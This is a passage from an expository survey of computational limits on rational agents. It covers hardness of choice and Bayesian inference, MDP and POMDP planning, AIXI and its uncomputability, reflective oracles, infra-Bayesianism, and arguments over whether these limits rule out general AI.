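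Camara proved that the approximation can be much better. He assumed that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm even with advice. Then, for this objective and many others, no tractable agent that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible value as the number of choices grows. A simple greedy algorithm guarantees at least half. (One step of the proof cites the theorem that relied on ETH, but the part of that theorem that survives is enough.)

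For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely states and 98 choices. In each choice the agent can take a shared gamble, which pays 1 in the same two states every time, or a private gamble, which pays 1 in a single state where no other gamble pays. The shared gamble looks better by itself because it pays twice as often. An agent that considers each choice separately therefore takes the shared gamble all 98 times, so it has a 2% chance of an income of 98 and otherwise gets nothing. The expected square root of its income is about 0.2.

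The greedy algorithm makes the choices in order, taking the earlier ones into account. It picks the shared gamble first. Another shared gamble would raise income from 1 to 2 in two states, adding 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, to the expected square root of income, while a private gamble adds 0.01. The algorithm therefore picks the private gamble in the other 97 choices. Its income is 1 in 99 of the 100 states, so its expected square root is 0.99. With 9,998 choices and 10,000 states, the agent that separates its choices gets 0.02, while the greedy one gets 0.9999.

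A common objection to theorems like these is that they concern the worst case. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara replies with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and, if it hasn't finished, pick something reasonable. Camara accepts that this may be a sensible way to choose, but the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time, so he thinks the definition needs to change.

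This reply defends the theorem but also shows that the theorem implies little about any particular agent. As Camara notes, an algorithm can memorise the best choices for any finite list of problems. Many restricted families of problems are also easy. For instance, if there is no risk, an agent that always prefers more to less can take the largest amount on offer in each choice.

### Hard signals and easy choices

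Camara's agent has exponentially many combinations to choose from. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that choice can be intractable with only two actions and two states if the agent must work out what its evidence means. In Liu's model, the states, actions, prior and utilities are fixed, and only the process that generates the signal varies. The agent knows exactly how this process works but isn't given the probability of each signal in each state. Similarly, a doctor might have the full design of a diagnostic machine without knowing how often it flags sick patients.

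Liu proved that, if P ≠ PP, a polynomial-time algorithm can always choose the best action only if the same action is best in every state, in which case the agent can ignore the signal. The doctor has no such action, because she should treat only patients who are sick.

The proof builds a machine that hides a counting problem, and we can do the same for the doctor, who should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/9. The machine contains a Boolean formula and assigns random truth values to its variables. If the formula comes out false, the machine flags a third of sick patients and about 5.7% of healthy ones. If it comes out true, the machine flags all sick patients and about 5.1% of healthy ones. One person in a hundred has the disease, so after a flag the posterior is

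1/18 + z/9

where z is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. If six of eight assignments do, the posterior is about 13.9% and the doctor should treat. In general she should treat exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, and deciding that is PP-complete. The machine has only two possible signals, a flag or no flag.

When the posterior is this close to the threshold, a wrong choice costs almost nothing, so one might hope that a small tolerance for error makes the problem easy. Liu considers an agent that must get at least a fraction c of the highest possible expected utility after every signal. The doctor can guarantee 90% by always treating, since the worst case is a healthy patient who gets 90 instead of 100. Liu's theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 90%. (Liu requires positive utilities, so the worst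 outcome should be worth slightly more than zero, which barely changes the figures.)

To see why, suppose the doctor could guarantee 91%. We could then use her choices to solve satisfiability problems. We make two copies of a formula, one with its first variable set to true and the other with it set to false. We then build a machine that flags a sick patient if random values satisfy the first copy, and a healthy patient if random values satisfy the second. If only the second copy is satisfiable, a flag proves that the patient is healthy, and treatment would give only 90%. So if she treats after a flag, the second copy can't be the only satisfiable one, and we can safely discard it. If she doesn't treat, we can discard the first copy for the same reason. We repeat this for each variable, then check whether the resulting assignment satisfies the formula.

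A weaker guarantee allows bad choices after some signals as long as the average is good. Never treating gives the doctor an average of 99, and perfect information would give her 99.8, so she can ignore the signal and still get at least 99.2% of the best possible average. Liu proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than this for every machine, even if the algorithm is randomised and may fail with some fixed probability. The proof assumes BPP ≠ SZK, which means randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem in SZK, a class whose hardness several cryptosystems rely on.

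For this weaker guarantee, sampling works if the number of possible signals is at most polynomial in the length of the machine's description. The agent simulates the machine many times for each state. When a real signal arrives, it looks up how often that signal appeared in each state and picks the action that does best on those counts. To get 99.5% of the best average with 95% confidence, Liu's bound requires about 400,000 simulated patients per state if there are two signals, and about 56 million if there are a thousand. Liu also proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples this kind of method needs must grow in proportion to the number of signals, and a machine that reports 300 yes-or-no findings has 2³⁰⁰ possible signals. The method avoids the difficulty with rare evidence only because the guarantee is an average, so it can do badly on signals too rare to appear in the simulations.

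### Planning when the agent sees the state

Most agents act many times, and each action affects what they can do later. The standard model of this problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. The goal is to maximise the expected total reward.

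The number of possible plans is enormous, but the agent doesn't need to compare them. Richard Bellman showed in 1957 that it can work backwards from the end:

V_t(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + sum over states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V_{t+1}(s′)]

V_t(s) is the highest expected reward the agent can get from step t onwards, starting in state s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. On the last step, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On each earlier step, it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state, using the values it has already computed for the step after. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K, this takes about K⁴ operations (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). With 100 of each, that is 100 million operations, which take a tenth of a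 second at a billion operations per second.

A state is a complete description of the world, so the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact that a warehouse robot must track, such as whether a shelf is full. A designer can describe the problem compactly with small tables, as in a Bayesian network, but this doesn't make it easy to solve. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that planning from such descriptions is EXPTIME-complete if the number of steps is unlimited. Some problems in EXPTIME provably need exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this planning problem in general, even if P = NP.

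An agent can avoid listing all the states if it only needs a good action for its current state. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published such a method, sparse sampling, in 1999. From the current state, the program simulates each action a fixed number of times, then repeats this from each resulting state down to a fixed depth. It then works backwards through this tree as Bellman's method does. With two actions and ten samples of each, a depth of five takes about three million simulated steps, whether the world has a thousand states or 2³⁰⁰. A depth of ten takes about ten trillion. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that any planner that can access the world only through a simulator needs time exponential in the depth.

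### A POMDP with three useful beliefs

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent has only incomplete evidence about the state. Suppose a helicopter crew is searching for a hiker who is equally likely to be in the north or the south valley. The crew can scan at most twice, and each scan subtracts 2 points from its score. A scan indicates the correct valley 80% of the time. Landing in the correct valley scores 100 points, and landing in the wrong one scores 0. The crew can also send a slower ground team through both valleys, which scores 70.

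The crew's belief state is its probability that the hiker is in the north. It starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 if the first scan points north. If the second scan agrees, the belief is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and if the second scan points south, the belief returns to 0.5. We can now work backwards:

- At 0.94, the crew should land in the north, which is worth about 94.
- At 0.5, with no scans left, it should send the ground team, which is worth 70.
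- At 0.8, with one scan left, landing is worth 80. A second scan agrees with the first with probability 0.68, so scanning again is worth 0.68 × 94.1 + 0.32 × 70 − 2, or 84.4.

The calculation is the same if the first scan points south, so the crew should scan twice, land if the scans agree, and otherwise send the ground team. This plan is worth 82.4 at the start. The crew has to remember both scans, because a second scan that points north should lead to a landing only if the first also pointed north. If the crew could act only on the latest scan, its best plan would be to scan once and land, which is worth 78.

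The belief also changes while the crew waits if the hiker might move between scans. If the hiker has a 10% chance of crossing to the other valley, a belief of 0.8 would fall to 0.74 before the next scan.

A POMDP is thus an MDP whose states are beliefs. In the example, if the crew could scan 30 times and the hiker stayed put, about a billion possible sequences of readings would lead to only 31 possible beliefs, because only the number of readings for each valley would matter. But with many hidden states, almost every history can lead to a different belief. Researchers call this the curse of history. The agent can round its beliefs to a grid, but the number of points in a fine enough grid can grow exponentially with the number of hidden states. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality.

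### How hard hidden states make planning

*Finite horizons.* Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The reason is that a POMDP can encode a game like the one that earlier illustrated PSPACE, which used this formula:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

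Before play begins, a hidden coin toss selects one of the two clauses. The agent sets a, sees a second coin toss set c, and then sets b. It gets a reward of 1 if the selected clause is true. Because it doesn't know which clause was selected, it can be sure of the reward only by making both true whatever the value of c, which it can do by setting b to the opposite of a. If the coins set both b and c, the highest expected reward is 7/8. The highest expected reward is thus 1 exactly when a player could always win against an opponent who controls the coins. The state only needs to include the selected clause, the current step and whether the clause is already true, so even a long game has few states.

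These problems are also in PSPACE, because a program can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time.

In a long game, a strategy that sometimes fails can have an expected reward extremely close to 1, so this argument covers only nearly exact planning. But *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites later proofs that even coming within a fixed distance of the best value is PSPACE-hard. Finding the best plan is still NP-hard when plans can use only the latest observation.

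Good plans can also be too long to write down. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that some optimal plans have no polynomial-size description, unless PSPACE equals a class near the bottom of the polynomial hierarchy. Golowich and colleagues extended this to nearly optimal plans, under a similar assumption about exponential-time classes. This limits what an agent can gain by learning a policy in advance, because no amount of training can fit such a plan into a network of moderate size.

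If a POMDP has an infinite horizon, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches a given value, as Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in a 2003 paper. This is because a belief is a number that can have any number of digits, so it can serve as unlimited memory. Suppose a hidden switch is on with probability 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. An action that turns the switch on with probability one half, and otherwise leaves it alone, changes this to 0.8125, or 0.1101 in binary, which adds a 1 right after the point. With such operations, deciding whether any sequence of actions ever reaches a threshold can be equivalent to deciding whether a computation ever reaches a certain result, as in the halting problem.

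This matters less if the agent discounts future rewards. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and rewards are between 0 and 1, everything after the first 88 steps adds less than 0.001 to the total. An algorithm can therefore approximate the best value to any desired accuracy by solving a long enough finite problem, though this may take exponential time. Only the exact comparison with the threshold is undecidable. Madani and his co-authors showed that, without discounting, even approximating the highest probability of reaching a goal is undecidable.

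Planning is harder still for a team whose members can't share their observations. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that finite-horizon planning for two such agents is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this planning problem has none either, even if P = NP.

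An agent that acts for ten steps, with two possible observations at each, may have to choose an action after any of 1,023 histories. With two actions, it has 2¹⁰²³ possible plans. A single agent can choose the best action for each history separately, because its belief contains all the information it needs, but a team can't. The value of one agent's action depends on what its partner will do, and the partner has seen different observations.

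In the hardness proof, two agents are each given one location in an exponentially large grid and must separately name the colour of tile that belongs there. Neither knows which location the other was given. They get the full reward only if their answers are consistent with each other and with the rules about which tiles may be neighbours. To be certain of success, they must have agreed in advance on a valid pattern for the whole grid.

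### Fast planning with informative observations

The POMDPs in the simplest hardness proofs give the agent no observations at all. Golowich and colleagues therefore asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

distance between predicted observations ≥ γ × distance between b and b′

where the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. In the helicopter example, the beliefs 0.8 and 0.5 are 0.6 apart. They give a scan a 68% and a 50% chance of pointing north, so the predictions are 0.36 apart, and γ is 0.6.

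They proved that in such a problem an agent soon forgets a mistaken starting belief. On average, the error after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ times the number of states. The agent can therefore plan using only its recent actions and observations, and the length of history it needs grows logarithmically with the number of states and steps. For a fixed γ and a fixed error, planning takes quasipolynomial time, roughly K^(log K) for a problem of size K. If K is 1,000, this is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ᴷ. This is a large improvement in principle, but the guaranteed running time is still far too long to be practical, and the constants in the exponent make it longer.

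Observability is a strong condition. Suppose a robot is in one of four rooms, and its sensor gives one of two readings with equal probability in each: A or B in room 1, C or D in room 2, A or C in room 3, and B or D in room 4. The readings distinguish any two rooms to some extent. But all four readings are equally likely if the robot is equally likely to be in room 1 or 2, and the same is true if it is equally likely to be in room 3 or 4, so γ is zero.

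In November 2026 Dobson and colleagues proved a similar result for a weaker condition, decodability. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some method of guessing the state from the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The robot's sensor meets this condition with ρ = 1/2, because each reading is possible in only two rooms. For any fixed ρ and error, planning again takes quasipolynomial time.

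Their algorithm doesn't rely on forgetting. If the agent knew that one of its guesses was right, it could start from that state and ignore everything before it. It never knows this, but with ρ = 1/2 the chance of 20 wrong guesses in a row is less than one in a million. The algorithm therefore keeps a short history and the probabilities of when the last correct guess occurred. Rounding these probabilities to a grid leaves few enough cases to plan for. A designer can find the best ρ for a sensor in polynomial time, but computing the best γ is NP-hard.

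Every POMDP is decodable to some extent, since a random guess among S states is right with probability 1/S. But the exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ, so the algorithm takes exponential time if the observations are useless. Other fast methods assume that the agent can reach only a small variety of beliefs, or that randomness in the world makes the distant past irrelevant.

Golowich and colleagues used ETH to argue for two lower bounds. The first is that no algorithm can plan in observable POMDPs in time K^o(log K), which would make their own algorithm close to optimal. The second is that planning can take exponential time if the observations only distinguish each pair of states, as the robot's do. Dobson and colleagues still assume ETH when they state the first bound. Because ETH is false, it no longer supports either bound, but nobody has found algorithms that beat them.

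The Satisfiability Hypothesis should restore most of both results. A proof of the first from ETH has to turn a formula with n variables into a planning problem of size at most about 2^√n. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the same reduction rules out running times of K^((log K)^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0, so planning in polynomial time would still be impossible, even with good sensors. The second result is only that planning takes more than 2^(Kᶜ) steps for some constant c > 0, and the conversion rule of Brunner and colleagues gives a bound of the same form, possibly with a smaller c. The results on PSPACE, NEXP and undecidability do not depend on ETH.

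## Universal Bayesian agents that no computer can run

The planners in the previous section start with a correct model of the world, even when its current state is hidden. An agent in an unfamiliar world also has to learn the model, so it needs a prior over possible models. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer can generate, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter used it to define AIXI, an agent that no computer can run. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats this "universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

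### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose we feed a universal computer, which can run any program, with random bits from a fair coin. Solomonoff's prior probability of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = sum over all programs p whose output begins with x of 2^(−length of p)

A fair coin, flipped once per bit, produces any particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024 and any particular 20-bit program with probability about one in a million, so simpler explanations, which have shorter programs, start with more weight.

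A toy version has only three programs. The first is two bits long and prints 1 forever. The second is three bits long and alternates between 1 and 0. The third is also three bits long and copies the coin tosses that come after it, so its output is random. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which we rescale to 50%, 25% and 25%. Each time a bit arrives, the agent multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the bit, then rescales again.

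| Bits seen | All ones | Alternating | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 101 | 0% | 89% | 11% |
| 1010 | 0% | 94% | 6% |

After 1010, the agent expects another 1 with a probability of about 97%.

The real prior does this with every program at once. If some computable probability distribution generates the data, the predictions converge quickly to the correct ones. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound on the number of errors. If a forecaster who knows the true distribution makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a constant times √E.

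Solomonoff's prior depends on a program's length but not its running time. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that a short program can need a huge amount of computation to produce its output. The prior can therefore favour explanations whose predictions no real agent could compute in time.

### Where the halting problem comes in

We can add a fourth program, two bits long, that prints 1010 and then starts a search. It prints 0 if the search succeeds, and otherwise searches forever and prints nothing more. After seeing 1010, the agent should expect a 0 with probability 66% if the search will succeed, but only about 3% if it won't. The agent therefore can't calculate the probability of the next bit without knowing whether the search ever ends. The full mixture contains every program, so predicting from it exactly would require solving the halting problem.

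The agent can still approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to the total when its output matches x. The total never falls and it converges to M(x), but the agent can't compute how much weight is still missing. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall. Predictions are *limit computable*, meaning a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although there may be no way to compute how close the latest guess is.

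### AIXI

At each step t, AIXI takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. Its hypotheses are programs that give the probabilities of percepts for any sequence of actions. AIXI mixes them all:

ξ(e1...et | a1...at) = sum over all hypotheses ν of w_ν × ν(e1...et | a1...at)

The prior weight w_ν is larger for simpler programs. If AIXI's lifetime is m steps, at step t it takes the action a_t that achieves the maximum in

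max over a_t of sum over e_t of ... max over a_m of sum over e_m of (r_t + ... + r_m) × ξ(e1...em | a1...am)

(Dividing by the probability of the history so far would turn this into an expected reward without changing which action is best.) The helicopter crew's calculation had the same form, with a maximum for each choice and an average for each scan, but it involved only two valleys.

Recent work has widened this family of agents. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an agent that predicts its future returns without modelling the environment.

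Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is uncomputable. They assume that some program computes its actions. One could then write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. This environment is itself a program, so AIXI gives it some positive weight, say one in a million. AIXI follows its own program and receives no reward. As it learns to predict this, the value it expects from continuing, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below one in a million. But the environment is consistent with every percept so far, so its weight is still at least one in a million, and deviating is worth at least that much. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption.

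Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Imagine an oracle that can tell whether any ordinary program halts. A machine with this oracle can compute everything that is limit computable, but it can't solve the halting problem for machines like itself. That would take a second, stronger oracle, and so on. Leike and Hutter worked out how many levels of oracle are enough for each version of AIXI:

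| Version of AIXI | Exactly the best action | Within ε of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| Infinite horizon, original definition | 3 | 2 |
| Infinite horizon, revised definition | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary computer can approach the first level, but no higher level, by making a series of guesses. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should need no more than the first level if it is to guide practical research. Exact optimality adds a level because increasingly accurate estimates of two actions' values may never settle whether the values are equal.

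The original definition for an infinite horizon adds another level because it counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. It also leads to strange choices. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards, the original AIXI chooses the second. Under the revised definition, which counts every reward the agent gets, AIXI chooses the first.

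The nearly optimal version of the revised AIXI is therefore limit computable but still uncomputable. For some choices of universal computer, running it would solve the halting problem. Planning isn't the main obstacle. An agent that discounts future rewards at a computable rate can compute nearly optimal actions if it already knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never ends.

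### AIXItl

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) proposes AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps before each action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get. Before it starts, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. At every step, it runs all the programs it kept and takes the action with the highest estimate. By Hutter's measure, it does at least as well as any program within these limits that has a short enough proof.

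Hutter's earlier paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* gives the time for the proof search as of order k² × 2ᵏ for proofs of up to k bits. AIXItl runs this search only once, but each action then takes time of order t × 2ˡ. A program length l of 100 bits is about the length of a twelve-letter word, while a small neural network with a million one-byte parameters is eight million bits long. Even with l at 100 bits and a running time t of one millisecond per program, a single action would take about 40 billion billion years.

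*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that AIXItl's program-length limit, l, would have to be impossibly large even to simulate one person's surroundings. Susumu Katayama proposed stronger variants in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018), but according to the 2022 survey they have the same problem with computation time.

AIXItl also uses computing time inefficiently. It takes t × 2ˡ steps to match programs that use only t. A designer could instead run a single program that uses all t × 2ˡ steps, a type of program that AIXItl excludes from its search.

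### When Bayes' rule itself is uncomputable

Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, but even an agent with a computable prior can't always compute its updated beliefs. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) constructed two quantities with a computable joint distribution and proved that no program can compute the distribution of one given the other.

The first quantity, N, is a program chosen at random from a numbered list of all programs. The second, X, is a number between 0 and 1. Its binary digits are fair coin flips, except that if program N halts after exactly k steps, digit k is 0 with probability 2/3. Sampling X is easy, because a computer can run program N for k steps before it generates digit k.

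Suppose an agent observes X and, to find the posterior over N, compares program 17 with program 5, which is known to run forever. If program 17 also runs forever, X leaves the odds between them unchanged. If it halts, X multiplies the odds by either 4/3 or 2/3, depending on the digit at the halting step. Computing the posterior even fairly accurately would therefore be enough to tell whether program 17 halts.

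So no general algorithm for Bayesian inference can exist, however slow. This matters for probabilistic programming languages, in which a user describes a model as a program and leaves the inference to software.

But the construction depends on observing infinitely many digits of a real number exactly. Ackerman and colleagues also proved that conditioning is computable when the observations are discrete, so inference in the Bayesian networks of earlier sections is computable, though it can be intractable. Conditioning is also computable if the measurement includes independent noise with a computable, bounded and sufficiently smooth density. The noise hides the distant digits that contain the answers to the halting problem, although it didn't make Cooper's networks easier to solve exactly. Agents with ordinary sensors should therefore seldom face this kind of uncomputability.

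### Worlds that contain the agent

Bayesian guarantees usually assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realisability. Although AIXI considers every program, its hypotheses do not include a world that contains AIXI. This is because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses.

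A bounded agent has a similar problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a detailed model of the whole world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. The agent might store the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe in a short program, but it couldn't work out most of their consequences, and it needs those consequences to test the hypothesis against evidence. (Logical induction is one attempt to deal with this kind of uncertainty.)

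For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The agent starts with equal odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which gives odds of more than 400,000 to 1 for one of the two false hypotheses. As the tosses continue, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent alternates forever between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other. While it believes in 60%, it will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, though the ticket is worth only 50 cents.

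Even without realisability, the agent's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most log(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior probability of h and loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For the coin this is one bit, however many tosses there are. But if both hypotheses are bad, doing nearly as well as the better one doesn't make the agent's beliefs accurate. Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can fail without realisability, including calibration, estimates of averages and hidden variables, and the identification of causes. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well also depend on realisability.

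Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a badly chosen universal prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally, even when the truth is among its hypotheses. For example, if AIXI gives enough weight to a world that punishes any unfamiliar action forever, it may never try one and so never learn that it was wrong.

A simple way to include AIXI in its own world model is to apply Solomonoff's prior to its actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter tested the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI, in an environment where each percept is a copy of the last action. They showed that for some sequences of actions the agent never learns to predict these copies reliably. The sequences are uncomputable and chosen to make prediction fail, so joint AIXI might never produce them. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add up to 1 solves the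 problem for deterministic environments, but it is not known whether this works for random ones.

### Reflective oracles

Realisability is even harder when several agents try to predict one another. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player's program simulates the other's, neither simulation ever finishes. The general problem, which game theorists call the grain of truth problem, is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a Bayesian player who is uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using.

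In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano provided the main tool for solving it, the reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "does program T print 1 with probability above p?", even if T itself uses the oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random.

The random answers avoid the contradiction that makes a halting checker impossible. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle can answer at random.

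Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use such an oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class of strategies includes every computable one, and also optimal strategies for Bayesian players who are uncertain about the other players. In a known game that repeats forever, these Bayesian players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Players who don't know the game also converge to such an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and acts as if it were true.

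*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. If such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's, so it cooperates. The paper shows that a Solomonoff prior encourages such reasoning more generally, because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones.

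Reflective oracles put AIXI and its environment on the same level of computability, and some of these oracles are limit computable. But as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, the resulting agent still has unlimited computation. A real agent could only approximate the oracle's answers and would not know how long to wait for a good approximation.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a different response, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), for example, includes a model in which a hypothesis specifies one recommended action for each state. The hypothesis gives a lower limit on the expected value of the reward plus a score for the next state if the agent takes that action, and makes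 no predictions about the other actions. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the agent has no complete model of the world.

In the simplest case, the agent judges a policy by its worst expected reward over the set:

value of a policy = minimum over all distributions P in the set of the expected reward under P

When evidence arrives, the agent rules out some possible histories but keeps a record of the reward its policy would have earned in them. Without this record, the worst case could change after an observation and lead the agent to abandon a plan that was best from the start.

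*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first implementation of infra-Bayesian agents for reinforcement learning. In one test, an agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second machine, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, but with a uniform prior it also picks the second machine.

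In a harder test, one machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying machine also has a chance of costing the agent 1,000, which is about 1% judging by the reported losses. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which machine pays better, but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky.

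When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent's prior for risk was only 1%, it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. Under that prior, the expected loss from the trap is only 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.1 per pull, while the better machine gives 0.4 more reward on average. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior of 99% did as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

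When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to choose the worse machine on almost every pull. Its median loss, compared with an agent that knew which world it was in, was 39.6 out of a possible 40, while the Bayesian agent's was 0.4.

The experiment is also only an indirect test of infra-Bayesianism, which is meant for cases where the true world is missing from the agent's hypotheses. Here the Bayesian agent's hypotheses always included the true world, and the agent failed because its prior was bad. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which the state never changes. The hardness results of earlier sections will also apply to larger problems, because ordinary Bayesian inference is the special case in which each set contains a single distribution.

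## Whether these limits bind every generally intelligent agent

The hardness results so far concern agents that must get their beliefs or choices right on every problem of some general kind. Some writers conclude from such results that machines can never be generally intelligent, or that they can't become much more capable than people. The argument has three premises:

1. An ideal agent has to solve problems that are intractable or uncomputable.
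2. No physical machine can solve such problems, except when they are small.
3. A generally intelligent agent has to be an ideal agent or something close to one.

Earlier sections support the first premise and, if P ≠ NP, most of the second. Together, these two imply that no machine will exactly maximise expected utility in every complicated world. Adding the third premise implies that general AI is impossible. A more moderate argument replaces the third premise with the claim that greater intelligence means solving larger instances of hard problems. Since the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the instance, even an enormous machine would be only slightly more capable than a person.

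The claim that machines cannot be generally intelligent is hard to reconcile with human intelligence. People are generally intelligent, and there is no evidence that they solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. If the brain is a physical system that computes, any premises that rule out general intelligence in machines also rule it out in people.

One can avoid this by denying that a computer could do what the brain does. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems, and no model that we can build captures the behaviour of such systems. This argument does not depend on NP-hardness. They reject the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. They also dismiss AI's rising benchmark scores, because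 test questions leak into training data, many tests are badly made, and developers optimise for them.

Complex systems limit prediction. If small errors in a weather model double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend forecasts by only 20 days. Still, sailors manage in the same unpredictable weather by watching the sky and changing course. An agent can often act well in a system it can't model accurately, so the lack of an accurate model doesn't show that machines must fail where people succeed.

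Leaked test questions also can't explain solutions to problems nobody had solved. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also mention an AI that translated a codebase of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks.

### Whether designing an AI is intractable

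The existence of people shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that engineers can find a way to build it. The computational limits might apply to the search for a design. Suppose we look for a program that scores well across a wide range of tasks. There are 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so if no method is much faster than trying them all, the search is infeasible for large n.

Evolution produced a design for general intelligence, but this may have taken extraordinary luck. Even a very improbable event happens somewhere in an infinite universe, and there are people to ask about it only on planets where it happened. If so, we can infer little from our own existence about how hard the search was, and the practical route to AI would be to copy the brain.

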